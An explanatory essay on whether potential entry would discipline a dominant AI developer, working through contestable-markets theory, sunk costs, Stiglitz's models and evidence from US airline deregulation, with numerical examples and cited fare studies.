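# Potential Entry as a Discipline on a Dominant AI Developer

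## What does it mean for potential entry to discipline a dominant AI developer?

Potential entry is competition from firms that do not yet sell in a market but could enter if doing so became profitable. A company with no rivals may still hold down its price, or keep improving its product, because its managers expect a high price or an outdated product to attract rivals. Economists then say that potential entry disciplines the company.

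The question matters for AI safety because some people hope a monopoly would develop AI more safely. Developers in a crowded race have reason to skimp on testing to keep up, while a single dominant developer could, on this view, take its time. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the case that if competition becomes breakneck, monopoly in the hands of a responsible developer is preferable because it gives society time to understand and regulate the technology. They added that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But they also advised governments to keep the market open to new firms and to regulate whoever leads it much like a public utility. Keeping the market open is in tension with the hope that a monopolist would take its time, because if outsiders can enter quickly, a lone leader may have to price, spend and release as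 though it were still in the race.

### What a frontier developer sells and buys

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It sells chatbot subscriptions and access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. API customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text that goes into or comes out of the model. The developer needs researchers, engineers, data and specialised chips to make and run the model. It buys the chips or rents them from cloud companies.

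*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a later version of the same work, divides the costs into a large one for initial training, a smaller one for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low one for each answer it produces. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars and its growth since 2020 at about 3.5 times a year. A newcomer has to pay that cost before it has any customers, while a developer that already has many can spread it over all of them.

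### Rents, slack and the two kinds of cost

In economics, rent is profit above what a firm needs to keep its capital and staff in the business. Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year, and $7 billion would cover its chips, staff and data and give its investors enough to keep them invested. The other $3 billion is rent. Slack is room to spend on things that neither buyers nor competition require. This developer could spend $1 billion of its rent on studying whether its models deceive their overseers and still stay in business.

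A fixed cost does not change with the number of customers. A training run, for example, costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Some fixed costs are also sunk. Oxera's *Deconstructing entry barriers* (2018) gives the standard definition of sunk costs as fixed costs a firm cannot recover even if it withdraws from the market. A developer that gives up can rent out its chips, so much of what it paid for them is not sunk, but it cannot get back what it spent on training a model that nobody now wants. This matters for entry because a firm that can recover its money when it leaves risks little by trying.

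An incumbent is a firm already selling in the market, as OpenAI was in early 2023. An entrant is a firm that joins the market, as xAI did after Elon Musk founded it in March 2023. A follower is a firm that reaches a level of capability after the leader does. Meta was a follower in February 2023, when it released its first Llama language model, which was clearly below the frontier. A follower need not be an entrant, since a company may trail the leader for years while selling to the same customers.

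### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the argument against sheltering behind dominance is short.

1. A dominant developer earns rents.
2. Rents create slack.
3. Slack can pay for safety work that buyers do not reward.
4. A credible threat of entry removes the rents, and the slack goes with them.

A threat of entry is credible if an outsider could expect to make money by entering, even after the incumbent had responded. In the illustration above, suppose an outsider could offer the same service for $7.5 billion a year. The incumbent would have to cut its charges to about that level to keep the outsider away. Its rent would fall from $3 billion to $0.5 billion, which would no longer cover the $1 billion research programme.

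Each step is open to doubt. *All Happy Companies Are Different* (2014), a chapter of investor Peter Thiel's book *Zero to One*, is the best-known popular statement of the link from monopoly to rents and from rents to slack. Thiel writes that in 2012 American airlines made 37 cents per passenger trip on an average one-way fare of $178, while Google kept 21% of its $50 billion in revenue as profit. He infers that "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money", and that firms in competition cannot. The profit figures are good evidence of rents, but the evidence for what Google did with them is much weaker and consists largely of the motto "Don't be evil", which Thiel admits is partly a branding ploy.

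A company that can afford to spend on safety also won't necessarily do so. Vipra and Korinek worried that a few large firms earning monopoly rents might instead build more powerful, and more dangerous, models sooner than a competitive industry would. Frontier models need a great deal of capital, and these firms would accumulate it faster than many firms with small profits would.

Some safety work goes unrewarded because it prevents harm to third parties, a kind of harm that Bengio and colleagues point to. If someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers much of the harm but is not the developer's customer, so nobody pays the developer to prevent it. Other safety work does bring in money, because customers dislike models that give false or embarrassing answers. Safety work depends on slack only if it lowers risk to others, earns the developer nothing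 extra and is not required by law.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, which use it to cut their costs. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then add safety training of their own before deciding how much to produce. The firms bear the cost when the model misbehaves, so a safer model makes them better off. The provider can recover only part of that gain through the fee, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit or for the welfare of the market as a whole.

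Tsoy's provider has no rival, but it may still under-invest in safety because it cares only about profit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. I see no reason to expect a monopolist to do better on catastrophic risks, because a profit-seeking provider could recover even less through its fees when the harms fall on people outside the market. The third step of the argument therefore requires a dominant developer whose leaders want to spend on safety for its own sake.

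The idea that the threat of entry can restrain a dominant firm predates the computer industry. In "Creative Destruction", a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter (1950) wrote of competition from new products and technologies that "It disciplines before it attacks." He argued that a businessman alone in his field still feels he is in a competitive situation, and that "in many cases, though not in all" this will lead him in the long run to behave much as a firm under perfect competition would. Later economists worked out the conditions under which the threat of entry alone keeps prices at the competitive level. Those conditions, free entry and costless exit, are strict.

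### Actual and potential entry

A new firm is a potential entrant until it starts selling, when it becomes an actual one. For example, xAI was a potential entrant while it was hiring staff and training its first model, and became an actual entrant when it put that model on the market.

Competition authorities have found potential competition hard to handle. In a background note for the OECD's *Roundtable on the Concept of Potential Competition* (2021), Chris Pike and Takuya Ohno distinguish outsiders whose possible entry already affects the incumbent's behaviour from those that may affect it in future. They treat the first kind as an existing constraint and expect to find signs of it in market data and internal documents. For example, a dominant AI developer is already under discipline if it cuts its price on learning that an outsider has ordered enough chips to fill a data centre. Even a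 capable outsider exerts no discipline yet if the developer's managers have never heard of it or do not take it seriously.

Incumbents that do feel the threat of entry can try to buy the potential entrant instead of behaving better. Pike and Ohno describe how Visa, which held about 70% of the online debit market, offered $5.3 billion for Plaid, a company whose software connects financial apps to bank accounts. Plaid was planning a payment service that would compete with Visa's. The offer was more than fifty times Plaid's annual revenue, and the US Department of Justice argued that Visa was paying to protect its debit business. Visa abandoned the purchase after the department challenged it. The purchase would have removed the threat and left Visa's rents in place, which is the reverse of the fourth step.

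### The market at the end of 2026

No AI developer is dominant at the end of 2026. Several companies trade the lead, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, follow within months. The question is therefore whether the threat of entry would discipline a developer that became dominant.

The closest thing to a precedent is OpenAI in 2023. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead that year, and Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI's products and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. OpenAI also probably never earned rents from its large share, since it offered ChatGPT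 free at launch and many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

Entry has continued since. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief of June 2026, counts the developers and models on offer.

| OECD measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for cognitive tasks | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) |
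| Active text-to-text models | 22 (January 2024) | 453 (April 2026) |
| Developers reaching the price-performance frontier | 2 | 8 (about three years later) |

The price-performance frontier in the last row is the best quality a buyer can get at each price. The OECD measures quality with an index of common benchmarks, and it measures price as the API price per token. Developers typically stay on this frontier for only a few months before a better or cheaper model displaces theirs, and this happens to large technology companies as well as specialised laboratories.

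The eight developers on the price-performance frontier do not necessarily all have the most capable models, because a cheap, middling model can be on that frontier if nothing better sells for the same price. The total of 47 developers is an even weaker guide to how many have the most capable models. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms account for most of it, and expects the risks to competition to grow as chips, data and skilled staff become concentrated in a few firms.

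More importantly, the table covers only actual entry. Many firms entered while the market was growing quickly and no one controlled it. The table doesn't show whether a dominant developer would fear the next entrant enough to change its behaviour, and the circumstances that made it dominant might also have made entry harder. Korinek and Vipra describe one way this could happen. A laboratory with better models can use them to speed up its own research and build the next model sooner than its competitors can. If that advantage compounds, the leader's lead keeps growing, and the record of 2024 to 2026 becomes a poor guide to future entry.

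### Price, pace and safety

The threat of entry could affect the price a dominant developer charges, how quickly it releases models, and how much effort it puts into safety. These can change separately, so treating them as a single quantity called competitive pressure can be misleading.

Schumpeter thought price was the least important part of competition. In his view, the main danger to an established firm is a new product that makes its own obsolete, and the natural defence is to release new products first. Competition between AI developers has looked much like this. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor had taken first place on a popular leaderboard, where users compare models' answers. Those competitors were already in the market, though, and a developer facing only potential entrants might feel less pressure to move quickly.

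It is harder to say whether potential entry improves or worsens safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), theory and studies of other industries indicate that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety where fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. (A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as others join.) Frontier AI has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, but Korinek and Vipra judge its network effects much weaker than those of social media and other platforms. Direct studies of safety spending in AI were lacking when the 2025 report came out. In one case of Tsoy's model, by contrast, the competing firms that buy the language model generally invest more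 in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because a safer model lowers a firm's costs and helps it take business from the others.

The effect of potential entry depends on the kind of threat. Suppose outsiders could match the leader's models, but only after six months. The leader could charge a high price for each new model until the copies arrived, and its rents might remain large for as long as it kept releasing new models. It would have money for safety research, but would lose a lot of revenue for every extra week of testing before a release. Now suppose the outsiders could immediately offer something nearly as good at a much lower price, but had little prospect of improving on it. The leader would have to cut its prices and might lose the money for safety research, but it would have no particular reason to hurry its next model out.

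## When can the threat of entry alone hold a monopolist to competitive prices?

The best-known answer is the theory of contestable markets, which the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out in a 1982 book. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) gives a shorter account. A market is contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. In such a market, even a firm with no rivals can only charge enough to cover its costs, because higher prices would attract an entrant.

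### What the theory assumes

Entry is free in Baumol's sense when the entrant has no disadvantage relative to the incumbent, even if entering takes a lot of money. The entrant can use the same technology, and customers think its product is just as good. If it leaves, it recovers what it spent to enter, apart from normal wear on its equipment. It also decides whether entry would be profitable based on the incumbent's pre-entry prices.

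That last assumption makes sense only if the incumbent is slow to respond. Lundy (1986), in *Evaluating the Operational Content of Contestable Market Theory*, distinguishes the time an outsider needs to set up, the time the incumbent needs to change its price, and the time the outsider needs to sell its assets and leave. The market is contestable only if the incumbent's price change takes the longest.

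When all this holds, the market is open to hit-and-run entry. An outsider sees a high price, enters, charges slightly less, takes the customers and leaves with its profit once the incumbent responds. An incumbent's price p is sustainable if it covers the incumbent's costs and no entrant could make a profit at p or any lower price, however much of the demand at that price it served.

### The contestable price in an example

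Suppose one firm sells a service for which demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold in a year. Each unit costs 20 to supply, and the firm has a fixed cost of 1,200 a year. Its annual profit is (P − 20)(100 − P) − 1,200.

A monopolist facing no threat of entry would charge 60. It would sell 40 units, earn 1,600 above its unit costs and keep 400 after paying its fixed cost of 1,200. But an outsider with the same costs could charge 59, sell 41 units and make 399. An outsider could profitably undercut every other price between 60 and 40 too. At 40, the incumbent sells 60 units and earns 1,200 above its unit costs, which just covers its fixed cost. Anyone who undercut that price would lose money, so 40 is sustainable.

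The contestable price therefore equals average cost, and the incumbent earns no rent. Buyers are 1,000 a year better off than at the monopoly price, and the firm is 400 worse off. In principle a price of 20 would be better still, since buyers would then get every unit that is worth more to them than it costs to supply, but the firm would lose 1,200 a year and need a subsidy to survive.

Baumol also showed that where two or more firms sell the same product in a contestable market, the price must fall to the cost of one more unit. At any higher price, an entrant could copy one seller and take a few extra customers from the other, earning more from each than it cost to serve them. In the example, that price is 20, which is too low for any firm to cover the fixed cost, so the market has room for only one firm.

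Contestability removes waste as well as rent. Baumol argued that any unnecessary cost invites entry, because an outsider could do the same job without it. A monopolist that spends money on safety for its own sake is therefore vulnerable to entry. Suppose the firm in the example spends 100 a year on safety work that its buyers do not reward. It must now charge about 42.7 to break even. An outsider that skipped the work could charge a little less and make almost 100 a year, so the incumbent would have to drop the work or lose the market.

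Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable". Most of the later argument has been about how much of the result holds in a market that is only roughly contestable.

### Raids when some of the money is sunk

The example can be made more realistic by changing two things. Let a share s of the year's fixed cost be sunk, so that an entrant pays it up front and loses it on leaving, while it rents everything else for as long as it stays. And let the incumbent take T years to cut its price, where T is at most one. A raider that charges just under 60 then earns about

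1,600T − 1,200s − 1,200(1 − s)T

before the incumbent responds and it has to leave.

If nothing is sunk, this comes to 400T, and a raid is profitable however quickly the incumbent reacts. If a tenth of the fixed cost is sunk, the raider pays 120 up front and then makes 520 a year, so it needs about 0.23 years, or twelve weeks, to recover that payment. If half is sunk, it needs 0.6 years, or a little over seven months.

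An incumbent that can respond faster than this can safely charge the monopoly price. A slower one has to lower its price until a raid is no longer profitable, which leaves it a rent of 1,200s(1 − T)/T a year. The table gives the highest price an incumbent can charge without making a raid profitable.

| Share of fixed cost that is sunk | Responds in one day | One month | Six months | Nine months | One year |
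|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1% | 60 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 40 |
| 10% | 60 | 60 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 40 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45.9 | 40 |

Baumol's result holds in every column when nothing is sunk. It also holds in the last column whatever the sunk share, because an entrant with a full year can fully use what it paid for. Otherwise, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the incumbent can respond. An incumbent that needs six months is under real pressure even when a tenth of the cost is sunk, while one that can change its price in a day is safe if an entrant would lose as little as 1.10 out of the 1,200.

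On the same figures, if a tenth of the cost is sunk and the incumbent takes six months to respond, it can keep a rent of 120 a year and spend up to that amount on unrewarded safety work without attracting hit-and-run entry. If it could respond in a month, it could keep the full 400.

### What the critics said

In a short 1983 comment, Martin Weitzman asked whether fixed costs can matter if none of them are sunk. In the example, a firm could rent everything it needs for a single day for about 3.30, make a year's supply at 20 a unit, and sell it from a warehouse. Its average cost would be barely above 20. The price of 40 would then be unsustainable, and there would be no reason for the market to have only one seller. On this view, a large firm has an advantage over a small one only if firms must commit to their fixed costs for some time, which makes those costs partly sunk.

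Weitzman's argument depends on a product that a firm can make quickly and store. An airline can't store seats on today's flight, and an AI developer can't answer questions that its customers have not yet asked. In *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, a summary of the early reactions, Amavilah (2012) suggests for a similar reason that contestability theory may be most useful for perishable goods. Amavilah also notes that fixed and sunk costs are hard to tell apart in practice, since a business that has one usually has the other.

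Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds, also writing in 1983, concentrated on delays. Changing a price is usually quicker than setting up a business, and an outsider who knows this has no reason to judge entry by today's price. Tye (1989), in *Infrastructure Costs and Contestability Theory*, reports that they called the assumptions behind hit-and-run entry "grossly unrealistic". They also worried that a market slightly short of perfect contestability might perform much worse than a perfectly contestable one. The table supports this concern when incumbents respond quickly. Raising the sunk share from zero to 1% moves the price from 40 to 60 if the response takes a day, but by only 0.3 if it takes six months.

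William Shepherd attacked the theory more broadly in 1984. According to Tye, Shepherd preferred to call it "ultra-free entry" and thought it described an extreme case of little general interest. He also considered it internally inconsistent, at odds with a large body of evidence, and without testable hypotheses. It is certainly odd that the incumbent does not react, because although it might overlook a small newcomer, the entrant in the theory takes all of its customers. The complaint about testing is less fair. If the theory is roughly right, prices should be closest to cost where entrants can recover most of their money and incumbents are slow to respond, and economists can check that. Airline routes became a favourite test, because an airline that abandons a route can fly its planes somewhere else.

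Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984), in *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, also tested the theory in laboratory markets with the costs of a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Sunk costs weakened the support for strong versions of the theory, and the markets developed in widely different ways.

Laboratory experiments can't show how quickly real incumbents change their prices, because the experimenters set that speed. Schwartz (1986) made this point in *The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory* and argued that only data from real markets could settle the question. He judged from the available evidence that incumbents respond quickly enough to make hit-and-run entry unprofitable, even where exit is easy.

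By 1986, Baumol and Willig, who had helped develop contestability theory, were making fairly modest claims for it. They wrote in *Contestability* that the theory had justified deregulation or immunity from antitrust law in "some special situations". They thought its value elsewhere lay in giving regulators tools for dealing with market power.

### Why a tiny sunk cost might be enough

Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, extended the argument by asking what an outsider expects to happen after it enters. Demand and unit cost are the same as in the example, but a single entry cost of 1, which an entrant can never recover, replaces the annual fixed cost. The incumbent charges 60 and earns 1,600 a year. If an outsider enters with an identical product and the two firms compete on price, they will undercut each other until the price reaches 20. The entrant will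 then cover only its unit costs and lose the 1 it spent to enter. The outsider can foresee this, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging 60.

Contestability theory would predict a price only just above 20, since there are almost no fixed costs to cover. Stiglitz's incumbent instead behaves as though no outsider existed, because competition after entry would be so fierce.

Stiglitz also considered gentler competition, such as Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the market sets the price. In the example, the price would settle at about 46.7 after entry, and each firm would earn about 711 a year above its unit costs. The outsider would therefore be willing to pay 1 to enter, and buyers would gain too, though the price would still be far above 20. Competition is also gentler when customers see real differences between the products. So a market in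 which firms compete less aggressively can be easier to enter, which makes the threat of entry more believable.

How far we can rely on Stiglitz's result depends on how certain the outsider is of a price war. Suppose the outsider thinks the incumbent might accommodate it, which would let it earn 711 in the first year. If entry costs 1, a chance of accommodation of about one in 700 is enough to make entry worth trying. If entry costs 500, the chance must be about 70%. Small sunk costs therefore deter entry only if outsiders are almost sure of a price war, while large ones deter it even when outsiders have considerable doubt.

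Stiglitz conceded much of this at the end of the paper. Real entrants may not be fully rational, or may not trust their rivals to be, and some will gamble on entering if they think the incumbent might hold back. He also allowed that markets with small sunk costs may not look very different from markets with none. His argument is therefore strong for large sunk costs but weaker for small ones.

Slow responses restore some discipline in Stiglitz's model, much as they do in the table. He added that when entry costs are very low, the incumbent may prefer to share the market with the entrant, and the two can then keep the price at the monopoly level. Sharing would not work in the original example, because two firms splitting sales at a price of 60 would each earn 800 above their unit costs, less than the fixed cost of 1,200 each would have. Sharing is a danger mainly where fixed costs are small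 compared with the available profits.

### Rents can disappear without a fall in price

Entry can threaten a monopolist's rents without benefiting customers, as an example from Stiglitz shows. Suppose the service requires a plant that costs 3,200, lasts three years and has no resale value, and that interest is negligible. A monopolist charging 60 earns 1,600 a year above its unit costs. If it replaces the plant every three years, it keeps an average of about 533 a year after paying for the plant.

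The incumbent is vulnerable when its plant is getting old. An outsider could build a new one, endure a price war until the incumbent's plant wore out, and then have the market to itself. To prevent this, the incumbent has to build each new plant before the old one wears out, which with these numbers means building every two years. That uses up the whole 1,600 a year. The price stays at 60, so customers gain nothing, and the incumbent has a spare plant standing idle half the time.

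So the threat of entry can eliminate the money for safety work even when it does not hold down prices. Determining whether a dominant AI developer is under pressure from potential entrants would require looking at its investment as well as its prices.

Stiglitz also described a market in which a newcomer with slightly lower running costs may drive out an incumbent that can recover some of its money by leaving. The newcomer may then charge close to the monopoly price itself, so prices hardly move. Stiglitz thought this was closer to Schumpeter's view of competition. An incumbent in such a market has reason to worry about being replaced, but cutting its price may not save it.

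More potential entrants do not necessarily keep a monopolist's prices competitive. In some of Stiglitz's models, an outsider stays away because it expects the next outsider to take the market from it. An entrant needs a period of profit to recover its sunk costs, and other firms waiting to enter shorten that period.

Firms and governments can also change how much of the cost is sunk. An incumbent may choose a technology with high sunk costs because this convinces outsiders that it will stay and fight. Governments can reduce entrants' sunk costs by making incumbents share facilities that would be expensive to duplicate. Tye describes how supporters of contestability at first favoured this for railways, where a company could run its trains on another's track instead of sinking money into its own.

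Baumol later opposed a version of the policy for merged railways. Tye attributes the change to a fear that direct competition would push prices too low for the railways to cover their total costs. In the first example, two firms that each had to pay 1,200 a year would also fail to cover their total costs if they competed the price down to 20.

### Signing up customers before entry

Baumol, Panzar and Willig argued in a 1983 reply to their critics that an entrant can sign up customers before it builds, rather than building first and hoping to survive a price war. The incumbent can cut its price as quickly as it likes, but it cannot win back customers who have already committed.

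In the raid example, the length of the contract takes the place of the incumbent's response time. If the entrant can sign customers for a year, as long as its sunk spending lasts, the incumbent can charge no more than 40, whatever share of the cost is sunk. If half the cost is sunk, the incumbent can charge 45.9 when customers will sign for only nine months, and 60 when they will sign for only six. *Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market* (Stefanadis 1999), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, reports that Baumol, Panzar and Willig found the same pattern and called markets with somewhat shorter contracts "almost contestable".

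Schwartz and Reynolds doubted that many entrants could offer contracts this long. Customers in many monopolised industries buy at the current price or on short contracts, so the reply seems to apply to few of these industries. Stefanadis answered that the possibility of long contracts may be enough to discipline a monopolist, even if nobody signs one.

If customers turned to long-term contracts, the incumbent and the potential entrant would compete to sign them, and the price would fall to average cost plus the cost of arranging the contracts. If arranging contracts costs more than selling from day to day, the incumbent and its customers can both do better without them, provided the incumbent keeps its everyday price low. If it raised the price, customers would start signing contracts. In a relationship that continues indefinitely, the incumbent's fear of this can be enough to keep it from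 raising the price.

Long-term contracts make the threat of entry effective only if customers could realistically sign them with an entrant. In Stefanadis's model, customers decide one after another, which makes it easier for an entrant to sign up enough of them. If they all decided at once, each might refuse for fear that the others would refuse too, since the contract is void if the entrant never enters. In the example, an entrant offering a price of 45 would need contracts for 48 of the 55 units that buyers want at that price to cover its fixed cost. A few large customers might coordinate on this, but thousands of small ones would find it much harder.

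Stefanadis's main example is American railways in the 1990s. By some estimates, 90% of rail customers could use only one railway, and some complained of paying 20% to 30% more than they would under competition. A few built their own track to reach a rival line. Houston Lighting & Power spent $24 million on ten miles of track. Southern, another utility, was spending $40 million on four such lines and said it had already saved more than that in freight charges. Railways then began offering better rates and service to customers who might build their own track.

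The case shows that a large customer can discipline a supplier that has enormous sunk costs. But the railways at first dismissed the plans as bluffs, and took them seriously only once they realised that building was not prohibitively expensive. Small customers, who could not afford to build, were less successful. The threat was also unusual, because the rival railway already existed and the customer needed only to reach it. An outsider planning to build an entire railway would have had to sink much more money.

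Stiglitz had anticipated the argument from contracts and doubted it for several reasons. Finding customers and negotiating with them costs money that an entrant can't get back, and in his model with fierce competition, even a small unrecoverable cost keeps entrants out. Contracts can also protect the incumbent, since customers who have signed with it are unavailable to anyone else. Stiglitz described a market where many firms are active but nearly all customers are tied to one of them. Only new customers are free to choose, and a single firm signs up each new group at the monopoly price. An incumbent can also promise in its contracts to match any competitor's price, which lets it respond almost instantly.

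It is particularly hard to sell a future invention through an advance contract. Stiglitz noted that it may be impossible to write a contract that specifies a new product, its price and its delivery date before anyone has developed the product. A company that has not yet trained its model could promise business customers a price, but it could not be sure how good the model would be. An entrant that planned to run an existing open-weight model could write a contract much more easily, because customers could test the model before they signed.

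### When the sunk cost is research

Stiglitz thought that potential competition would be especially weak in industries that depend on research and development. Two features of research favour a firm that is already large. A firm that pays a scientist for a year cannot recover the salary if the project fails, and a discovery is worth more to a bigger business. In Stiglitz's example, a discovery that takes $1 off the cost of making a widget is worth $1,000 a year to a firm that makes 1,000 widgets a year and $10,000 to one that makes 10,000.

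He modelled a patent race to see whether outsiders would at least make the incumbent work faster. The first firm to complete a fixed number of experiments wins. The incumbent and the outsider take turns choosing how many experiments to run, and each can see what the other has done. The incumbent's best strategy is to run a few experiments early and announce that it will match anything the outsider does. The outsider can then never get ahead, so it does not start, and the incumbent returns to the pace it would have chosen without a competitor. The threat of entry hardly speeds up research, and the incumbent keeps most of its profit.

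A dominant developer in this position would keep its slack and have no reason to hurry. This is close to what people who hope for a sheltered leader have in mind, but it requires the incumbent to see a rival's progress and match it in time. Stiglitz acknowledged that in another model, where firms choose at the same time, a firm that is behind can sometimes leapfrog the leader. AI developers can often learn about each other's chip purchases and hiring, but much less about each other's experiments. A leader might not discover that an outsider had found a better method until the outsider released a model.

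The patent race also has only one prize, whereas a company that is second to reach a level of AI capability can still sell its model. The number of laboratories that had overtaken the original GPT-4 by late 2024 suggests that sunk costs do not always block entry. But no monopolist was defending the market against them, and their investors may have been paying for a chance at future dominance.

How quickly a dominant AI developer could respond to entry would depend on what the entrant offered. If the entrant offered a similar service at a lower price, the leader could change its posted API prices within a day, and hit-and-run entry would fail unless the entrant had sunk almost nothing or had customers under contract. If the entrant had a clearly better model, a price cut would keep only some of the leader's customers, and the leader might need months to catch up. In that time, the entrant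 could recover a good deal of its sunk research spending. On these assumptions, a leader that wanted to discourage entry would gain more from keeping its models ahead than from keeping its prices low.

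## What did airline deregulation show about potential competition?

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. An airline that wanted a new route might wait two years or more for an answer. In the five months after the Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978, the board granted 3,189 nonstop route rights, more than the number of routes airlines were flying.

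In *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, Bailey and Panzar (1981) argued that contestability theory suited airlines particularly well. Neither was neutral, since Bailey sat on the Civil Aeronautics Board and Panzar had helped develop the theory. They pointed out that many routes had room for only one airline, because a large plane costs less per seat than a small one. In January 1980, a single carrier served about 69% of the nonstop routes they counted. But an airline can move its planes between routes, so it sinks little of their cost in any one route.

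Airlines changed their routes a great deal, opening 449 nonstop routes and dropping 332 in the year to July 1979. The airline already served both airports on 270 of the new routes, and it had to set up at both ends on only nine. Entry was easy for an airline that already had counters and staff in place, but that does not mean it was easy for other firms.

### A test while fares were still capped

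Bailey and Panzar's evidence came from a difference in how tightly the board capped airlines' fares. The board still set a standard fare based on distance. The big national airlines, known as trunk carriers, could charge up to roughly 5% more than the standard, while smaller "local service" carriers could charge up to about 30% more. A local carrier alone on a route could therefore legally charge much more than a trunk carrier, and presumably would if it faced no threat of entry.

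On routes of more than 400 miles, most local carriers with a monopoly charged about what a trunk carrier could have charged. On routes of 201 to 400 miles, they charged more than that three-quarters of the time. Trunk carriers had many planes suited to the longer routes but few suited to the shorter ones, so this is what we would expect if local carriers feared entry only where it was practical.

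Daniel Kaplan, an economist at the board, ran a regression on 43 local carriers' routes that supported the same conclusion. On routes under 400 miles, a trunk carrier's presence lowered the local carrier's fare by about 16% of the standard fare. On longer routes, it made almost no difference. Bailey and Panzar inferred that the threat of entry was already keeping fares down on the longer routes.

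The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Planes were scarce in 1979, and a trunk carrier would move one only to a route that earned more than its current one. Fare control limited how much the current route could earn. The local carriers may therefore have been matching a price that regulators had largely set, which need not have been close to cost. Bailey and Panzar also conceded that trunk carriers faced much less pressure on their own long routes, because small airlines did not have enough large planes to pose a threat there.

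### Fares depended on who was actually flying

A broader test compares fares on routes with many airlines and routes with few. If potential entry keeps fares at cost, fares should not depend on the number of airlines on a route, after allowing for differences in cost.

Graham, Kaplan and Sibley (1983) studied fares from late 1980 and early 1981 and found that they rose with concentration. They used the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms. Nomoto's Japanese review of the airline tests, *コンテスタブル市場仮説の検定*, reports that most of the rise came below an index of about 0.5, so fares rose more when a route lost its third or fourth airline than when it lost its second.

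Bailey herself then reached a similar result. Her 1985 book with David Graham and Kaplan used a much larger sample and found that airlines charged somewhat more on concentrated routes, so the markets were not perfectly contestable. The three noted that fares fell sharply when airlines founded after deregulation arrived, but that these newcomers had unusually low costs. The older airlines might still have been holding one another's fares down to their own, higher costs, as the theory predicts.

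Call and Keeler checked this in 1985 by looking at what happened when one of the older airlines entered a route. Such an entrant had costs much like the incumbent's, so if the threat of its arrival had already disciplined fares, its actual arrival should have changed nothing. Nomoto reprints their results for 89 busy routes:

| Fare, as a share of the regulated standard fare | Difference on routes a trunk carrier had newly entered |
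|---|---|
| Trunk carriers' highest standard coach fare | No significant difference |
| Trunk carriers' cheapest unrestricted fare | 23 percentage points lower |
| Average revenue per passenger-mile | 7.5 percentage points lower |

The third row is the better guide to what passengers paid, because many of them did not buy the cheapest unrestricted ticket. Even so, a drop of 7.5 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threat of entry had been enough to discipline fares. Defenders of the theory replied that it describes the long run and that airlines were still adjusting to deregulation. That was a fair point in 1985, but it became weaker as the years passed.

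Potential entrants still mattered. Morrison and Winston (1987), in *Empirical Implications and Tests of the Contestability Hypothesis*, compared the effect of a potential rival with that of an actual one, treating contestability as a matter of degree. Hurdle and colleagues (1989), in *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance in the Airline Industry*, found that they could explain fares best by counting potential entrants as well as the airlines already on the route. But they counted only potential entrants without a significant disadvantage in scale or in the range of routes they flew.

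### What an entrant could not take with it

New airlines could get planes more easily than airport gates, which cities often leased to established airlines for many years. Bailey and Panzar describe how Laker Airways, a British low-fare carrier, tried to get space at Kennedy Airport in New York. The international terminal was full, and the airlines Laker approached turned it down, although at least one of them had room to spare. Laker therefore checked in its passengers on Queens Boulevard and took them to the airport by bus.

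At four of the busiest airports, including Kennedy, an airline also needed slots, which are rights to take off or land at a given time. The airlines allocated slots among themselves by unanimous agreement, with immunity from antitrust law, so incumbents could block a newcomer without cutting fares.

Hubs made it even harder for an airline to enter one route at a time. The Transportation Research Board explains that in a hub-and-spoke network, a single plane from a small city carries people bound for many destinations, who change planes at the hub. A newcomer flying only between the small city and the hub has to fill its plane with the few who are going no further. Severin Borenstein's 1989 study of hubs found that a larger share of traffic, both on a route and at its airports, helped an airline charge more above cost. Federal Trade Commission economist Kleit (1991) acknowledged competitive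 problems but thought they called for limited changes rather than a return to regulation.

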